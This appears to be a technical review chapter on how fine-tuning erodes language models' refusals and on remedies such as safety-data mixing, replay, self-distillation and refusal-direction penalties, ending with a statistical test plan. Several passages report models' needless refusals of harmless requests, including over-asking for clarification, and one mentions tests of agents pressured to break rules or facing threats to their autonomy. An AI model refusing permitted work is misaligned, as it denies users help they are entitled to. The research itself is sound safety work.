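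For a language model, this means that reinforcement learning can fail on a very distant task in two ways. The model may never sample a success, so it learns nothing and forgets little. Or partial rewards may lead it to success through many updates, each of which can disturb old abilities that depend on the same weights. Neither happened to Chen and colleagues' language models. Under GRPO, the small Llama model drifted much further on Countdown than on the other tasks, but its average performance elsewhere didn't fall, so we can't tell from the simulation how distant a task must be before a real model starts to forget.

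## Keeping safety behaviour through fine-tuning

A developer who wants to fine-tune a model and keep its refusals can change the training data, the source of the answers, the loss, which weights are trained, or the training method. Most experiments on these remedies apply SFT to small open models. Some start from a safe model and check whether it stays safe while learning another task. Others train a model that lacks safety behaviour to acquire it, which gives only indirect evidence about whether a safe model would keep it.

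### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the task data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on pretrained LLaMA and Falcon models. The researchers started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 rephrased these as instructions and wrote safe replies, most of them refusals. The researchers then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and applied SFT with LoRA.

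Fine-tuned with no safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions in a manual check. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the data, substantially reduced harmfulness, as measured by a separate scoring model. General ability hardly changed. With 500 safety examples, for instance, accuracy on a reading test went from 77.2% to 77.1%.

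The safety examples also caused needless refusals. With 2,000 of them, the model reacted with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that look dangerous. Models trained on the original safety questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on those questions rephrased as instructions.

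*Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), Scale AI's account of its own work, describes SFT on a mixture of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. This training lowered the risk score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open NVIDIA model, from 25.8 to 20.8 on a benchmark of security threats without adding refusals. Further training on synthetic reasoning examples and with DPO lowered the risk score to 15.3 but raised the over-refusal score from 8.0% to 12.5%. The first result fits the idea that borderline and harmless examples prevent over-refusal, though a run without them would be a better test.

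Filtering out bad examples instead often works poorly, as Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports.

### Replaying the earlier safety training

Bianchi and colleagues trained their models to refuse and to follow instructions at the same time. Alssum and colleagues studied the more common case, in which a model first learns to refuse and is then trained on something else. They trained a pretrained Llama 2 7B model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half similar-looking but harmless requests with helpful answers. They then used SFT with LoRA to train it on grade-school maths, Python code, or labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

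They compared plain SFT with six methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another. Three of these methods replay stored safety examples, here one for every 20 task examples:

- **Dark experience replay (DER)** stores the safety-trained model's logits with each example. During task training, it penalises the squared difference between the current logits and the stored ones.
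- **A-GEM** computes the gradient s of the loss on stored examples. If a step along the task gradient g would raise that loss, it replaces g with g − (g · s / s · s) s, which removes the conflicting part.
- **Refresh learning** trains on stored and new examples together, with a small unlearning step before each update.

The other three methods don't use replay. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the safety examples. Learning without forgetting (LwF) runs the network on the task prompts and penalises changes in its last hidden state, the numbers from which it computes the logits. MagMax merges the models after training by keeping, for each weight, the larger of the changes from safety training and task training.

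Each table cell shows the harmful-response rate, averaged over three test sets, followed by the score on the new task, both in per cent.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
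| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

Replay kept the harmful-response rate below 2% in every case, and most of the apparent drop in task performance is within the noise. DER scored 2.8 points lower on maths, which is about one standard error on a 500-question test, and solved three fewer of the 164 code problems. Refresh learning's 8-point drop on film reviews is too large to be chance. EWC preserved safety behaviour poorly during fine-tuning on maths and severely impaired the learning of code.

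It isn't clear how much the more elaborate methods add to plain mixing. Alssum and colleagues compared the two only when a tenth of the task data was harmful. After maths training on such data, the harmful-response rate was 76.7% with SFT alone, 5.8% with safety examples mixed in, and 2.3% with DER, one of the more elaborate methods. DER needed few stored examples, since cutting its store from 250 to 50 raised the rate only to 3.5%.

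The over-refusal figures also come from runs with harmful data. After maths training, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 1.3% for SFT and 3.0% for LwF. We don't have the rate before task training, so we can't tell whether DER added these refusals or preserved ones that the model already made. The SFT model refused almost no prompts, harmful or harmless, so its low over-refusal rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart.

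Replay requires safety data, and a company that adapts a downloaded model rarely has the developer's data. The company could instead send the original model harmful requests, along with harmless requests that resemble them, and store the answers. These should work about as well as the developer's data if the original model handles both kinds of request properly. DER would need the original model's logits even if the company had the developer's data.

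### Answers closer to the model's own

Other remedies change who writes the answers to the task prompts. SFT changes a model most when it trains on answers the model would rarely give, so answers in the model's own style should change it less.

A developer can keep an outside expert's content and change only the wording. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) has several leading models answer each safety prompt, uses a judge to choose the safest and most useful answer, and then has the model in training rewrite that answer in its own style. For general prompts, the model in training writes the answers itself.

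Rewriting doesn't correct flaws in the content. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), student models trained on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe, even though o1-mini complied with only 3.1% of jailbreak prompts. The paper suggests that training amplified o1-mini's few mistakes, and that some of its careful, partly helpful replies were too close to being unsafe.

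In **trajectory-mixed supervision (TMS)**, Khan and colleagues retrain the starting model on a mix of the supplied answers and answers from ten checkpoints of an ordinary SFT run. These targets are more varied than a single reference answer, and most are closer to what the model would write.

On competition maths, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 62.8% of problems after TMS, 62.4% after SFT and 63.5% after GRPO. Given 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 74.0%, 66.0% and 73.9%, so TMS seems to preserve more ways of reaching an answer than SFT does. These figures need checking, because in the same table a majority vote among the SFT model's answers was right on 68.0% of problems. If both measures used the same 100 answers, the majority vote can't be right on more than the 66.0% of problems for which at least one answer was right.

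TMS needs no reward or checker, but it requires a second training run and ten generated answers per prompt. The answers are all to task prompts, so TMS protects refusals only if changing the model's behaviour less on the task also changes it less on harmful requests.

**Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT)** uses newly generated answers throughout training, and its teacher is a copy of the model that can see the reference answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested this teacher on tool-use problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 42% of the time alone and 100% with the reference answer in view. The teacher's answers were 0.68 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. The 0.68 figure describes only the teacher, so it doesn't establish how far the student drifts.

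SDFT was most useful when the training data lacked reasoning. The researchers trained OLMo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model, on medical questions with final answers only. SFT shortened the model's average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT shortened the average answer only to 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

SDFT used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7 points better with a 14-billion-parameter model. Student models sometimes picked up phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as an opening reference to a text that only the teacher had been given. Ignoring the loss on the first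 few tokens suppressed these phrases. SDFT also did not work well for large changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to reason at length when it had not done so before.

In those experiments, SDFT caused much less forgetting than SFT. But the researchers measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, none of which tests refusals. They also chose each baseline's settings by its score on the new task, which Joshi and colleagues found can lead to severe forgetting under SFT. When Joshi and colleagues tested refusals, SDFT preserved them better than SFT after training on the bar exam and slightly worse after training on chemistry.

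*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also gives evidence for training on fresh answers rather than fixed ones. Its models learned less about programming and forgot more when they imitated a fixed set of the teacher's successful answers than when they learned from the teacher using answers they generated themselves. The tests of forgetting again covered general abilities.

Some researchers have used the same approach to teach safety. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Erichson and Dong had reasoning models write their own answers and learn from a frozen copy of themselves that had safety guidance in its prompt. With the same data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers. The advantage was 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 5.49 for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and smaller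 for models larger than these. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher of the same size whose pretraining had included safety. The student became more resistant to attacks when it wrote the training answers itself, but when the teacher wrote them, the student was sometimes less safe than after ordinary safety training.

A student can also inherit a teacher's needless refusals, but it doesn't have to. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma 3 teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and its student refused 10%, so an exact copy of the teacher would have been less helpful. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student showed no over-refusal on them.

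These experiments suggest that adding harmful requests to the prompts, and using the original model as the teacher on them, could protect refusals during task training. Shenfeld and colleagues tested something similar for general abilities. After SFT, they distilled from the original model on general prompts, which restored only part of what SFT had removed.

### Penalties on drift and on refusal directions

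A developer can also add a term to the loss that penalises drift from the starting model. Its effect depends on which prompts are used to compute it. On harmful requests, the penalty is almost the same as replay, because the average SFT loss on the starting model's own answers equals KL(start || tuned) plus a constant. Mixing in refusals sampled from the starting model therefore penalises drift on harmful requests, and the share of refusals in the data sets the strength of the penalty.

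LwF penalises drift only on task prompts, and it worked surprisingly well for Alssum and colleagues, given that maths problems have little in common with harmful requests. This may be because LwF restricts the model more than a KL penalty would, since it penalises changes to the last hidden state even when they would barely affect the output. The drawback was that LwF had the lowest maths score of all the methods. Its figures also need checking, because the main tables give identical harmful-response rates for LwF with and without harmful data in the mixture.

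Qi and others traced refusals to the first few tokens of an answer. They proposed a penalty that restricts changes to those tokens much more than to the rest, so the model can still learn to change the body of its answers. The penalty should suit tasks whose answers start in a way the model already favours, and hinder learning when the task calls for a new opening, such as a single letter. Erichson and Dong's results fit this focus on early tokens, as their method made its largest updates near the early tokens that determine whether a model complies.

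**RefusalGuard** acts on the network's internal activity. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first find a small set of directions in the original model's activations that control refusal. They then freeze the model's weights and train small modules that edit its hidden states, with the loss

task loss + λ × average of ‖P × edit‖²

where P keeps only the part of each edit that lies along the refusal directions. The modules can change everything else without penalty.

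Most of the RefusalGuard results concern training on ten harmful examples, but the experiments also included harmless data. After training on medical exam questions with ordinary LoRA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 33% to 38% of harmful requests on three test sets. With RefusalGuard, it answered 4.0% to 5.2%, and its accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5%, compared with 79.2% with ordinary LoRA.

Unlike LoRA, RefusalGuard edits hidden states instead of weights and adds a penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty provides most of the protection. With λ at zero, the harmful-response rate after training was 41%. It was 12% with λ at 0.1 and 7% with λ at 0.5, the same as before training. The task score also fell as λ increased, from 78.1% to 77.2% and then 74.9%.

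There are reasons for caution about these results. On grade-school maths, the paper reports more exact matches (83.5%) than correct answers (81.0%) for the LoRA model, although it defines an exact match as the stricter measure. Cao and colleagues found that LoRA training on maths usually changed compliance by only a few points, but in this paper the same kind of model answered more than a third of harmful requests after such training. The safety measures cover only harmful requests, so they would not show whether RefusalGuard also increased refusals of harmless ones. And if the directions for refusal overlap with those for a new skill, as *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* suggests they might, the penalty will make that skill slower to learn.

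Smaller updates are the easiest remedy to try. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, LoRA prevented nearly all of the loss of refusals that full fine-tuning on 100 examples caused. But LoRA isn't sufficient alone, since Alssum and colleagues used it in all their runs, including the one that ended with a harmful-response rate of 66.0%. A lower learning rate removed most of the forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' reruns, but finding a rate that preserves refusals requires testing refusals at several rates.

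### Reinforcement learning and the order of training

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with SFT for teaching safety to reasoning models. Its reinforcement learning uses a learned reward model and a KL penalty, so it is closer to RLHF than the RLVR used in most of the experiments on forgetting is. The prompts for reinforcement learning come from STAR-1, a set of safety examples with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The paper also tests SFT on SafeChain, another safety dataset. AttaQ scores safety from 0 to 1, AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that a model refuses, and the last two columns show reasoning scores in per cent.

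| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, before | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT, SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
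| SFT, STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

Reinforcement learning gave the safest version of each model, but its lead over the better SFT run was small. The choice of SFT data made a much larger difference, and SafeChain left Qwen3 less safe than before. Reinforcement learning didn't always preserve reasoning better, since Qwen3 scored lower on GPQA-Diamond after reinforcement learning than after SFT on STAR-1. Both safety tests consist of risky requests, so they don't measure whether the models also became more likely to refuse harmless ones.

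A better argument for reinforcement learning is that it doesn't depend on finding answers that suit the model. SFT on STAR-1 raised the first model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but raised the score of Granite 4.0 Tiny, an IBM model with a different design, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the answers, because DeepSeek-R1 generated them and the first model had already been trained on its outputs. Granite also started out safer, which left less room for improvement.

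Reinforcement learning needs a reward and many sampled answers, but a narrow safety run can be cheap. In a run that took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186, Scale AI used it to train another Nemotron model to decline requests that profile people by guessed traits such as religion. The share of these requests it declined rose from 8% to 59%, and it still completed 99.8% of lawful versions of the same tasks.

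Developers can also choose when to train on safety data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, more safety training before the task training gave little protection. A method called Lisa alternates between safety data and task data during training. In Alssum and colleagues' test on harmless maths data, Lisa reduced the harmful-response rate to zero, but the model scored 19.6% on maths, compared with 22.0% with DER and 24.8% with SFT.

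Safety training can also come after fine-tuning on the task. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with 35 steps of SFT on good answers, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* found that general SFT restored suppressed refusals. Lost safety behaviour may therefore be easy to recover. But a final safety stage can damage the new skill, and neither experiment compared this approach with mixing the same examples into the task data from the start.

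### Teaching good traits with SFT

Because SFT can change a model's broad traits, developers can use it to teach good ones, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers listed desirable traits and had Gemini 3.1 Pro invent situations in which each one mattered. Pro answered each prompt under a system prompt describing the trait, then revised the answer in a separate conversation to match the trait more closely while keeping it realistic. The researchers filtered out poor and repetitive examples, removed the system prompts, and trained Flash on the remaining examples, generally mixed with its regular SFT data.

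The four tests were deliberately different from the training examples, which were single requests for difficult advice. In one test, Flash played a therapist whose client described growing delusions. In two others, it worked as an agent and faced pressure to break rules or a threat to its autonomy. In the fourth, another model spent five turns trying to make Flash violate a trait. SFT improved results on all four tests, by amounts the researchers describe as mild to significant, and general ability stayed about the same.

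The main danger was teaching Flash an unwanted habit along with the intended trait. The researchers wanted Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and the examples showed it doing so sensibly. But because nearly every example included a request for clarification, Flash began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". Nobody would notice such a problem by reading one example at a time, so the researchers built a tool to find patterns across the whole dataset. Deleting the examples that contained a pattern only partly removed it from Flash's behaviour. After they deleted the examples that opened by validating the user's emotions, Flash still opened that way 20% of the time, down from 26%.

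Training a finished model on the new examples alone was more likely to cause strange behaviour than mixing them with ordinary data. For instance, the synthetic examples included no tool use, and Flash sometimes became worse at using tools. In a test of whether an agent would break rules, a failure to use a tool can be mistaken for a principled refusal.

The researchers also tried two alternatives. The first was training on documents that describe Gemini as having the traits, before any chat training. This helped on most of the tests, but it took many weeks to get right and often damaged other abilities, and early versions could list the traits without showing them in conversation. The second was a variant of DPO, which they tried because ordinary DPO made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the good ones more likely. The variant was occasionally slightly better than SFT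 but harder to keep stable, and they concluded that it wasn't worth using.

### A worked test plan

A company that plans to fine-tune an open chat model on 5,000 customer-service conversations should first choose its test prompts, settings and judge, and decide how much loss of safety behaviour it will accept. It should also test the starting model, because without that result it can't tell whether a harmful-response rate of 12% after training is an increase.

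**How many prompts.** If a model answers a share p of n prompts harmfully, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 prompts and a rate of 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 4.2 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. The margin falls to 2.6 points with 500 prompts and 1.9 with 1,000. Even if none of the answers to 200 prompts is harmful, the true rate could still be 1.5%. Sampling five answers to each of 200 prompts is less informative than sampling one answer to each of 1,000, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

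**Which prompts.** The table gives a reasonable minimum, with margins calculated for the assumed rates.

| What to measure | Prompts | Number | Assumed rate, % | Margin, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers to plain requests | SORRY-Bench | 440 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | WildJailbreak, harmful half | 200 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Refusals of harmless look-alikes | XSTest, safe half | 250 | 5 | 2.7 |
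| Refusals of ordinary requests | AlpacaEval | 805 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy on each old ability | Maths, code and instruction following, with written answers | 500 each | 70 | 4.0 |
| Success on the new task | Conversations kept out of training | 500 | 80 | 3.5 |

The company should add some pairs of its own, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests requests like these because a higher refusal rate isn't necessarily a better policy. For customer service, one pair might be a request to get into someone else's account and a request to reset the user's own password.

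The models before and after fine-tuning should answer the same prompts with the same template and sampling settings. The template can matter more than the training. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, the Gemma teacher refused 32% of harmless requests under one template and 12% under another. Running the starting model twice shows how much the results vary without any training.

The company should then compare the answers prompt by prompt. Suppose that 20 of 200 harmful requests got harmful answers before training and 32 did afterwards, a rise of 6 points. Treating these as two separate samples gives a margin of 6.6 points, so the rise could be chance. Now suppose that 16 requests went from safe to harmful and 4 went the other way. The margin for the paired difference is

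1.96 × √(16 + 4 − (16 − 4)² / 200) / 200 = 4.3 points

The rise is therefore probably real, and lies between 1.7 and 10.3 points. If about a tenth of prompts change outcome, the company needs roughly 430 prompts to measure the rise to within 3 points, or 960 to measure it to within 2.

**Repeated runs.** These margins account for the choice of prompts but not for random variation between training runs. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed moved the compliance rate by a median of 5 points. The company should train with at least three seeds and test the model it intends to release rather than rely on an average.

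A smaller test, run repeatedly during training, can show when refusals start to disappear. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* runs one eight times per pass through the training data, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and one answer to each. The final test should use different prompts from those used to choose a checkpoint, because the chosen checkpoint may have scored well by luck. If eight checkpoints all have a true harmful-response rate of 10%, the best of them could easily score 7% on 200 prompts.

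Someone should read about 50 answers that the judge marked as harmful and 50 marked as safe, without knowing which model wrote them. This would expose cases where the judge counted a single-letter reply as harmful or a failure to use a tool as a refusal.

Suppose the company would accept a rise in harmful answers only if the top of the interval was below 3 points. The model in the example fails because its interval reaches 10.3. The company could then lower the learning rate, mix in a few hundred of the starting model's own refusals and its helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and train again. If it tries several remedies, it should keep a fresh set of prompts for the last test, since the best of several attempts will look better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.
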